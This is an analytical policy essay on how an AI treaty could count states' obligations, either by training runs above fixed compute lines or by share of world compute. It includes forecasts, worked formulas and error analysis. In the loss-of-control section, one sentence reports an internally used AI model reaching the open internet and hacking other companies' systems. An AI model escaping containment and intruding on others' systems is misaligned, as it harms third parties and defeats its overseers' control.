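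### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable model than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. If the estimate is right, a treaty that added up training compute would have given more weight to the weaker model. A treaty that counted runs would have given them equal weight, provided that both were above its threshold.

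The comparison weakens Heim and Koessler's argument less than it might seem. They claim that compute determines capability only for a given design and training method, and they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer who gets better at post-training can therefore produce a stronger model from a smaller run. If that happened with GPT-5, it counts against their advice to measure only pre-training, because that measure would leave out the compute behind some of the improvement.

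The correlation between training compute and capability holds over many orders of magnitude, so one contrary pair of models can't overturn it. A run of 10^26 FLOP will almost certainly produce a much better model than a run of 10^23 FLOP in the same year. But the correlation is much less reliable between two frontier models whose training compute differs by a factor of two or three, and a threshold close to the frontier would have to separate models that differ by about that much.

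### How many months of lead compute buys

Total share can be tested in a similar way. If a state's total compute determined how good its best models are, a state with far more compute than its rivals should also have far better models. Only the United States and China have enough compute and good enough models to compare.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, uses chip production to estimate the US compute advantage over China. If China gets no AI chips through exports or smuggling, the institute expects the United States to have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The result depends on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Unrestricted sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The institute says a large advantage would let the United States train more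 frontier models, support more AI companies and run more capable agents. It gives the advantage as a ratio and doesn't convert it into months.

Fist and colleagues, at the same institute, estimate that Chinese models are around eight months behind the frontier, but they base this on past trends rather than on compute.

A rough conversion is possible under two assumptions: each state's largest run is proportional to its total compute, and both states know the same training methods. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fourfold a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth another doubling of compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together these amount to roughly a tenfold increase each year, so a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind:

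lag in months = 12 × log10(compute ratio)

The table applies this formula to three estimates of the US advantage. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Futures Project, gives a lag for a scenario in which the United States has five times China's compute. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, from the AI news publication Transformer, states a lag without showing how it follows from the ratio.

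| Source | US compute relative to China's | Lag by the formula | Lag the source gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | 8 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Transformer | About 10 times | 12 months | About 7 months |
| Institute for Progress | 21 to 49 times (chips made in 2026, no exports) | 16 to 20 months | None |

The lags that sources give are clearly shorter than the formula predicts. Transformer's figure of seven months matches Epoch AI's average for how far Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, although the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The compute ratio is also uncertain. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from another US think tank, CSIS, reports that the United States had only about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, but that the gap in computing power was larger.

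The lag is probably shorter partly because American compute is spread over many companies and uses. The AI Futures Project argues that the amount of compute in a single project is what matters. In its scenario, China holds 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world's total, into one national project. That would be about the same share as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, even though the United States has several times as much total compute as China.

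Researchers at laboratories with little compute can also follow the leaders by hiring their staff or working from public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers also benefit from simply knowing that a result is possible.

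A total-share measure would exaggerate the difference between the best American and Chinese models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. Duties proportional to those shares would be about seven times as heavy for the United States, although China's best models are only months behind. That ratio might be fair for risks that depend on how much AI a country can run, but hard to defend for risks that depend on its most capable model.

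### Which measure fits which risk

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers state the outcome they want before they design a threshold, and that they be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value. For a treaty, this means first deciding which risks the duties are meant to address.

Some risks come from a single dangerous model, wherever its developer trained it. Help with biological weapons is the clearest case. Fist and colleagues cite research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. They also expect attackers to benefit more than defenders, because attacks depend more on information and defences more on manufacturing. A terrorist group would need only one copy of a capable model and enough chips to run it, so the amount of compute in the country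 where the model was trained makes almost no difference to this risk.

Frontier-threshold counting tracks this risk better than total share does, and the simplest version, checking only whether a state has any run above the threshold, probably tracks it best. Once one model with a dangerous capability is freely available, a second adds little risk. The number of runs matters more for accidents and theft, since each developer is another place where they can happen. Adding up the FLOP of those runs seems hard to justify for either purpose, because a model trained with ten times the compute isn't ten times as easy to steal. All three versions would miss small models trained on biological data unless the treaty set a lower threshold for them, as the US executive order did.

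Loss of control also starts with a single model. Fist and colleagues mention a recent case in which a model OpenAI was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A count of frontier runs is a reasonable guide to where such incidents might begin, but how far the harm spreads would depend partly on how many copies are running, and so on total compute.

Other risks grow with a state's total capacity. A government that wanted AI to read all of its citizens' messages would need many chips, whoever had trained the model. Replacing large numbers of workers or running a large force of autonomous weapons would too. Total share tracks these risks better, especially the risk that one state will dominate the others, because dominance depends on how much compute a state has relative to everyone else.

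A state's share of total compute is a less suitable measure where the absolute amount of compute matters, as it does for the speed of automated AI research. If every state tripled its compute, each would keep the same share, but their laboratories could run three times as many experiments. A treaty could use shares to divide duties between states, but it would need another measure to decide how heavy those duties should be overall.

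A state's capacity for cyberattacks depends on both how capable its model is and how much compute it has. A state with a very capable model and few chips could find serious software flaws but attack only a limited number of targets at once, while a state with many chips and a weak model would find few flaws worth exploiting. A count of frontier training runs would leave out a state that only runs another country's model, even on a huge scale. Total compute share would include that state but would not distinguish it from one that uses the same amount of compute only to recommend videos.

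## The arithmetic that links the two measures

### Five imaginary states

The five states in the table below are imaginary and unrelated to states A to E in the earlier table. Their world has 20 million H100-equivalents, about the real total at the end of 2025. State A loosely resembles the United States. Its largest training run uses roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4's, which is the largest run known to Epoch AI. State C's data centres hold a million chips that all serve foreign customers, and nobody there trains a model. States D and E have identical fleets of 20,000 chips each. Other states hold the remaining 15% or so of the world's compute.

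| State | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Largest run (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Over 1% of world compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 million | 70% | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 million | 10% | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1 million | 5% | None | No | No | Yes |
| D | 20,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| E | 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 × 10^25 | No | No | No |

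A treaty with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives duties to State D but not to State C, although C has 50 times as many chips, while a treaty with a threshold of 1% of world compute gives duties to C but not to D. Raising the FLOP threshold to 10^26 exempts D, but no FLOP threshold could cover C, because C has no runs to count.

C's place in the last column depends on how chips are attributed to states. The table assigns chips to the state where they are located. If the treaty assigned them to the user's state instead, and C's customers were all in A, then A would have 75% of the world's compute and C would have no duties under any of the three rules.

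The 10^25 line also separates D from E, whose largest runs differ by 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in a little over four days. Renting the chips would cost about $3.75 million at the price Heim and Koessler assume. This difference seems too small to justify giving one state all of the duties and the other none.

The 1% line also creates a cliff at 200,000 chips, where a state with 199,000 would escape the duties of a state with 201,000. D and E happen to be far from it. A treaty could avoid cliffs under either measure by making duties rise smoothly with the share or with the total FLOP of all runs, but it would then have to measure every state fairly precisely, not only those near a line.

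The measures also give different gaps between the states. State A has 700 times as many chips as State D, but its largest training run is only 42 times as large, and a yes-or-no test at 10^25 FLOP gives both states the same result.

### How long a state takes to cross a line

Suppose that a state's largest training run uses R FLOP today and that its largest run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the largest run will use R × g^t. The state crosses a threshold T when R × g^t = T, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

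t = ln(T/R) / ln(g)

If a state's largest training run uses 10^24 FLOP and that figure grows fourfold each year, it reaches 10^25 FLOP in ln(10)/ln(4), or about 1.7 years, and 10^26 FLOP in about 3.3 years. The next table gives the years to 10^25 FLOP for other starting points and growth rates. The last row shows how much time a state gains if the treaty raises the threshold tenfold.

| Largest run today | Growth of 2× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
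|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP (state E) | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Extra time from a line ten times higher | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. A state behind the frontier may well have a different growth rate. Its training compute could grow faster for a while if it copies known methods and buys chips, or much more slowly if it can't get the chips. Epoch AI also has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the trend may not describe the most recent runs.

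The extra time in the last row doesn't depend on where the state starts. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended for the EU, would delay every state's crossing by about 17 months if each state's compute grew fivefold a year. A treaty body that needed three years to agree on each tenfold increase would fall steadily behind.

The formula treats growth as smooth, but real training runs come one at a time. State E's largest run will stay at 9 × 10^24 FLOP until one of its developers finishes a larger one. That might take a year, and the new run might be well above the threshold. The "four weeks" in the table is therefore best read as a sign of how close E is to the threshold.

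### What a fixed line captures as runs grow

The crossing formula covers the yes-or-no version of frontier-threshold counting. The version that adds up the FLOP of all runs above the threshold behaves differently, in a way that depends on how the world's training compute divides between large and small runs.

Let M be the size of the largest run in a given year. Suppose that the part of all training compute that goes into runs of size x or smaller is

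(x/M)^k

The expression equals 1 when x = M, as it must, since every run is at most as large as the largest. The number k describes how top-heavy the distribution is: the higher k is, the more of the compute goes into the biggest runs. Forecasters who fitted this curve to past models found a k close to 1. Runs at or below a threshold T take up (T/M)^k of the total, so the part in runs above the threshold is

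1 − (T/M)^k

With k = 1 and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this comes to 80% when the largest run is 5 × 10^25 and 98% when it is 5 × 10^26. The answer doesn't depend much on the exact value of k. With k = 0.8 the figures are 72% and 96%, and with k = 1.2 they are 86% and 99%.

The number of runs above the line follows from the same assumption. When k = 1, every equal step in size contains the same amount of compute, so the runs between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP use as much in total as those between 4 × 10^26 and 4.1 × 10^26. Small runs use less compute each, so there must be more of them per step. If C is the world's total training compute for the year, the number of runs of about size x in a small step dx is (C/M) × dx/x, and adding these up from T to M gives

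number of runs above T = (C/M) × ln(M/T)

The table assumes that total training compute is always seven times the largest run, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

| Largest run of the year | Part of training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Runs above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 80% | 11 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 98% | 27 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 99.8% | 44 |

At fivefold yearly growth, each row comes about 17 months after the one before. The number of runs above the line keeps rising by about 11 a year, but the summed FLOP soon includes nearly all of the world's training compute. By the year of the last row, a treaty that summed only the runs above 10^25 FLOP would get almost the same result as one that summed every training run in the world.

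As the threshold erodes, the yes-or-no version therefore admits more and more states until it no longer distinguishes between them. The summed version still distinguishes between large and small contributors, and it becomes less arbitrary because the cut-off excludes less, but the treaty body has to keep track of a growing number of fairly ordinary runs.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under the table's assumptions, the number of runs above a fixed threshold would rise from 10 to 20 in about 11 months, so the threshold would serve this purpose only for that long. A threshold kept at one tenth of the largest run's compute would capture about 16 runs and 90% of training compute every year.

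The curve describes all the world's runs, and a single state's runs may not follow it. If they do, the erosion affects large states first. State A would already have 98% of its training compute above the 10^25 line and state B 95%, while state D would have 17%. But a small state like D may have only two or three runs. The curve is then of little use for estimating its share, and the treaty would count whichever of its runs were over the line.

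### Training compute is not total compute

Summed FLOP approaches total training compute as the frontier moves on, but the two measures still wouldn't agree, because most AI compute doesn't go into the runs that produce released models.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final training runs with their spending on all research and development compute, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. They accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The totals exclude compute used to serve users.

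These figures measure spending, not computation. Companies tend to keep their chips busier during a final run than during experiments, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual FLOP. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Excluding the company's video models lowers the figure to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound.

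Suppose two states each spend $1 billion a year on research and development compute. The first has companies like OpenAI and spends $96 million of it on final runs, while the second has companies like MiniMax and spends $226 million. If both buy chip time at the same price and use it equally well, the second would have a little over twice the summed FLOP. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, which would produce this kind of gap. They call the evidence inconclusive, since Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its ratio is close to OpenAI's. If the pattern is general, summed FLOP would make followers look like larger contributors than their total compute suggests. State C would score zero on summed FLOP however far the frontier moved.

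A FLOP line can still be translated into a share of world compute, given some assumptions about how a state uses its chips. Rearranging the European Commission's formula for training compute gives the number of chips that a run needs:

chips in the run = T / (L × H × U)

where L is the run's length in seconds, H a chip's peak speed and U the utilisation. Dividing by the fraction of its chips that a state gives to one run then gives the size of the state's whole fleet. Take a run of 90 days on H100s at 40% utilisation, in a state that gives a tenth of its chips to the run. A run of 10^26 FLOP then implies a national fleet of about 320,000 chips, or 1.6% of the present world total. Typical utilisation in large runs is 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, and this range moves the answer between 1.3% and 2.1%.

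So today a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a threshold of 1% of world compute would cover states of roughly similar size. In the first table, they differ only over state C. The two would diverge as world compute grew. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the same 320,000 chips would be 0.26% of the total after two years and 0.04% after four. If treaty drafters chose equivalent thresholds at signing, one would soon cover far more states than the other.

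The assumption about a tenth of the chips is the weak part of this conversion. Over 90 days, state A's largest run would need about 1% of its chips and state D's about 19%, so a single conversion rate would fit neither state well.

### A constant share of a growing total

A threshold set as a fixed share of total compute avoids erosion because it moves with the total. But a state's share can stay constant while its capabilities increase enormously.

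The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If sales continue to grow at that rate, the installed stock will eventually grow at the same rate. (It tripled in 2025.) A state that stays at 1% of a total growing 2.5-fold a year has, after four years,

2.5^4 ≈ 39 times

as much compute as it started with. In the example, it goes from 200,000 H100-equivalents to 7.8 million, more than half of what state A has today. At 40% utilisation, its initial fleet would have needed over ten weeks to match A's largest run, and the later one would need less than two days. Under a treaty based on shares, its duties wouldn't have changed. With threefold growth the increase would be 81-fold.

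States below the line also add chips. The crossing formula gives the time a state needs to reach a larger number of chips if R is its present number, T is the larger number and g is the growth of world compute. If States D and E, which hold 0.1% each, kept pace with the world, each would have 200,000 chips after ln(10)/ln(2.5), or about 2.5 years. A state with that many chips on the day of signing had duties, but D and E would still hold 0.1% and have no duties.

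A state's share can also fall while it keeps all its chips. If state C stopped buying chips today and world compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, C's share would drop from 5% to below 1% in about 21 months. Its duties would then lapse, though its million chips would still be running. One state's purchases can release another state from its duties. If A doubled its fleet to 28 million chips and nobody else bought any, a state with 300,000 chips would drop from 1.5% of the world's compute to 0.9%.

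This is a defect only for risks that depend on the absolute amount of compute. For those risks, C's million chips can do at least as much harm as before, and probably more, because better software lets each chip run more capable models. Pairing the share measure with a fixed amount of compute could address this, but it would bring back the problem of setting a number that goes out of date.

### How errors in the data affect each measure

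The scores above all assume perfect data. An error in a training-compute estimate flips a yes-or-no score only if it moves a run across the threshold. State A's largest run is 50 times the 10^25 threshold, so its compute would have to be underestimated by more than 98% to make A's score wrong. For state D, an underestimate of about 17% is enough.

The European Commission allows a 30% margin on estimates, which is wide enough to permit such errors. A developer in state D whose run really used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith, since 130% of that is just over 1.2 × 10^25. A developer in state E whose run used 9 × 10^24 could report 1.28 × 10^25. Both developers would have followed the rule, but E would have the duties instead of D.

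Outsiders have much less information than developers. Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, whose 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. The best grade is mostly for models whose developers publish the details. Suppose a treaty's inspectors had estimates of that grade for D and E, with errors that followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The probability that a run was above 10^25 FLOP would be 61% for D and 44% for E, so the inspectors would do only slightly better than chance at telling which side of that line each run fell on. For state A, even an estimate of the worst grade would give a 97% probability.

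Monitoring the chips would also leave uncertainty. Even if inspectors knew that 20,000 H100s had run for exactly 14 days, the usual range of utilisation would put the training compute between 7.3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning widens the range because it keeps chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 20% or less for it.

The definition of training compute can affect the result as much as its measurement. Developers sometimes make a new model by averaging the weights of several existing ones, which takes very little compute. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the original models toward the new model's total. If E's developer had trained two models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and averaged them, the new model would count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and E would cross the threshold without another training run.

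Errors near the threshold distort the summed version less than the count, at least for big states. Wrongly leaving out a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would lower A's total by a fraction of a percent, but it would still give D a score of zero.

With shares, most errors change a state's result in proportion to their size. If inspectors overcount D's chips by 20%, D's share rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, which would hardly affect its duties if these rise smoothly. But when the world total is the sum of what each state declares, one state's error also changes the other states' shares. Suppose that A hides a fifth of its chips and declares 11.2 million. The apparent world total falls to 17.2 million, so A's share falls only from 70% to 65%. B's share rises from 10% to 11.6%, and an honest state with 180,000 chips goes from 0.9% to just over 1%, which gives it heavier duties because A lied. A fixed FLOP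 line avoids this problem because each state's score depends only on its own runs.

An independent estimate of the total, from chip sales for example, would stop A's false declaration from affecting the others, but it would have its own errors. A state with 150,000 working chips would have 0.75% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If only 16 million of those were in operation, its share would be 0.94%, and if only 12 million were, it would be 1.25%, so the state could be above or below a 1% threshold. The ratio between two states' shares would be the same in all three cases. A treaty that used shares only to divide fixed costs among its members in proportion to their compute would therefore not need a figure for the world total.

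## Forecasts and counts of models above fixed lines

### From a compute budget to a number of models

More models exceed a fixed compute line as training runs grow. How fast the count rises depends on how many large models developers train. In April 2025, the researchers Kumar and Manning published a forecast, up to the end of 2028, of how many models would exceed the EU AI Act's line of 10^25 FLOP and the AI Diffusion Framework's line of 10^26 FLOP.

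Their data were 296 models from 2017 to 2023, from Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. Only a handful of models had passed 10^25 by then, too few to extend into a trend. Kumar and Manning instead forecast the compute and asked how many models it would allow:

1. Project the world's AI compute for each year.
2. Take the part that goes into training, leaving out inference and other uses.
3. Divide that part between small and large runs in the same proportions as in the past.
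4. Work out how many models of each size the compute allows, and count those above each line.

The proportions in step 3 follow the curve (x/M)^k, with k close to 1. Suppose the largest run of a year uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and all training that year totals 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. With k = 1, runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP account for 18% of the total, or 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs in that range average about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP each, which gives 16 runs.

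The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval: 45 to 148). The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date hardly changes, at 14 to 16 a year.

If the medians are right, raising the EU's line tenfold would only halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028, whereas in early 2025 it would have removed nearly all of them.

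Kumar and Manning checked the method's output against the real counts for 2020 to 2023. This is a fairly weak test, because the method also drew on data from those years. It gives little evidence of how well the method predicts counts above the two lines, since so few models had reached them.

The forecast depends heavily on two assumptions. Its database includes only notable models, so it leaves out large models that few people use or cite. It also assumes how compute is split between training and other uses. In the example above, halving the year's training compute while keeping the largest run the same size would halve the number of models between the two lines, from 16 to eight.

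Evidence on the split is limited. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. If both figures are right and spending is a fair guide to computation, only about 5% of OpenAI's compute went into the runs that produced its released models.

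### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) came out a month later. It starts with the number of notable models released each year, which has grown by about 18% annually since 2010. It then assigns each future model a size relative to the year's largest run, drawn from the distribution of sizes between 2010 and 2024. Kumar and Manning's compute budget limits how many models there can be, whereas Epoch AI only checked afterwards whether the world could power all of them. The first version failed this check, so Epoch AI lowered the projected cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

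The median scenario has 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the total above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 is 61. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, 56 models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the total is 528.

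Epoch AI's median forecast reaches 80 models at the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's. The two forecasts are closer on the number of models near the frontier, for which Epoch AI's median in 2030 is 11. Most of the remaining difference could come from how much training happens outside the largest run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the world's training compute is about five times that of the largest run. The formula for runs above a line gives 11 or 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest run at that ratio, and 16 at a ratio of seven.

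Epoch AI tested its method on past data more strictly than Kumar and Manning did. Using only data up to 2022, the method predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five across four thresholds. Using only data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. An error of five is small for a forecast of 235 but large for a forecast of 10, so the test supports the general direction of the forecasts more than the figure for any one year.

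The 2030 figures are probably too low as counts of all models, because many models above older lines never become notable. When Epoch AI made the projection, at least 324 models were likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Epoch AI estimates that for lines two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the real number could be four or more times its projection. The 10^26 FLOP line would be at least that far below the frontier by 2030 if the largest run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as the median scenario assumes.

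Neither forecast directly predicts what a treaty would count. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, as one model. It also ignores the effect of regulation. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP might make it slightly smaller if crossing the line brought expensive duties.

### Counts so far

Epoch AI has also listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from around the middle of 2025. Another 22 models are probably below that line, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they reached it. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a third model above 10^26.

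The table puts these counts beside the forecasts. All the figures are running totals.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33, or up to 55 with the uncertain ones | 2 | Epoch AI's list |
| Start of 2026 | No figure | 10 | Epoch AI's projection |
| Late 2026 | No figure | At least 3 | Epoch AI's list and Grok 4 |
| Start of 2027 | No figure | 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) | Epoch AI's projection |
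| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning's forecast |
| Start of 2030 | No figure | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) | Epoch AI's projection |

Not all of the 33 models are certain to be above the line. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of them and gives no figure for eight. It includes OpenAI's video model Sora, for example, because Sora's output looked better than that of a Meta model just under the line and OpenAI had enough chips for a run above it.

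Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many closed language models from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known training compute and reads off the compute that matches each closed model's scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's line, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

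Nine of the 25 models with a figure are between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough for an error of that size to matter. Inflection-2.5 is in that range partly by assumption. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered it at 10^25 because it performs better than Inflection-2, whose developer had reported that amount. So the list gives a decent estimate of how many models are above the line, but a treaty body couldn't use it to decide which ones are.

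Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of late 2026. A list would cover only the EU market, and it could include models that the Commission designated for reasons other than compute.

### How the forecasts have fared

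It's too early to judge the forecast for 10^25. There were 33 models above that line in mid-2025. To reach Kumar and Manning's median of 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release about 38 a year, more than the total released by mid-2025. To reach the low end of the interval, 103, they would have to release only 20 a year.

Outsiders know of far fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than Epoch AI projected. Its median scenario had 10 by the start of 2026, when three were known. Even its conservative scenario has about 10 by the start of 2027.

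Some of this shortfall is probably real. Both forecasts appeared in spring 2025, before GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model being much larger than the last. Following the pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI could get similar improvements much more cheaply by training existing models to reason. Josh You expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

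Secrecy may explain the rest of the shortfall. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online post also written without the companies' figures, guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, may have used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute in pre-training. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Including both models would bring the total to five, still half of the median scenario's figure for the start of 2026.

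The uncertainty is much greater for 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which extrapolates the energy use of computing, assumes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the frontier runs of 2026, less than Grok 4 had already used. If the largest run had instead kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, 14 times the paper's figure.

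Outsiders have also lost their main way of estimating the training compute of closed models, which was to infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because they use extra compute on each answer and the old relationship between scores and training compute may not hold for them. Most frontier models are now reasoning models. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 could be five or 40, and no public evidence rules out either.

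I therefore don't think the low count shows that the forecasts failed, or that it should do much to reassure anyone who wants a fixed line.

 Under a treaty, the count would have to come from the developers' own reports, with inspections to back them up.

### Two kinds of erosion

The forecasts deal with only one way a fixed line loses its meaning. As runs grow, the line covers models, and states, that are no longer near the frontier. GPT-4, the leading model of its time, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25, is also above the EU's line, although Grok-3 used about 42 times as much compute as Metabrain. A treaty with that line would count both Saudi Arabia and the United States as having a run above it.

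As training becomes more efficient, capable models can also fall below the line. In 2025 Epoch AI gave estimates of the efficiency gain that ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At about threefold, the middle of that range, a model as good as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. It would take 1.7 × 10^24 at the slowest rate and 6.7 × 10^22 at the fastest. To keep its line at a fixed level of capability, a treaty body would have to lower it tenfold every four years at the slowest rate and about every 17 months at the fastest.

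Building on someone else's model saves far more compute than general progress does. *Thomson* (2026) describes models that a developer made by continuing the training of existing frontier models, so that a country could have its own AI. The larger one took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which a cluster of 1,000 chips would complete in under four days. The developer notes that this is well below 10^25 FLOP. A state that acquired a strong model this way would score zero under frontier-threshold counting.

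Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. A treaty that counts every run would at least count the large model's run if both models belong to the same company, but if the large model belongs to a company abroad, the state with the small model again has a count of zero.

Extra compute on each answer can also make up for a smaller training run. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute per answer. This hundredfold reduction is possible, but not an established average, and the developer must use the extra compute every time someone uses the model. This affects total-share counting less than it affects counting training runs, because the chips that produce the long answers are part of the state's total.

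Growing training runs are a reason to raise the line, and more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The recital on Hannes Snellman's page lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware together as reasons to adjust the EU's line, although they call for opposite changes. Better algorithms make a model below the line more capable, while cheaper computation puts more ordinary models above it. Treaty members who disagreed about which effect mattered more could each cite good evidence, and the line would probably stay where it was.

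### A line that moves with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold solves the first problem by moving automatically. The usual version covers every run within a factor of ten of the largest to date. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a compute figure, only four are clearly above that, and two more are right at it.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that tying thresholds to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. The EU AI Act already uses a partly relative standard. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes it as defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. The Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only a proxy for that definition, and it becomes less accurate as the most advanced models improve.

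A treaty could also use rank. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were in the top five by training compute when they were released. This keeps the number of frontier models small even if many models are close in size, whereas the number released within a factor of ten of the largest could range from three to 56 in 2030, depending on the scenario. But under a ranking, a state's duties would depend on how much compute other states' models used. A state whose model ranked sixth would have no duties for it, even if it used nearly as much compute as the fifth.

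The main objection to any relative line is that it rises whether or not the models below it have become safer. Suppose that when the treaty begins, the line is at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a model needs 10^26 FLOP to give real help with a biological weapon. If the largest run then grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years the line is at 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, but the dangerous capability takes only 1.1 × 10^25. A model with that capability would have needed twice the line's compute at the start, and now needs less than a hundredth of it.

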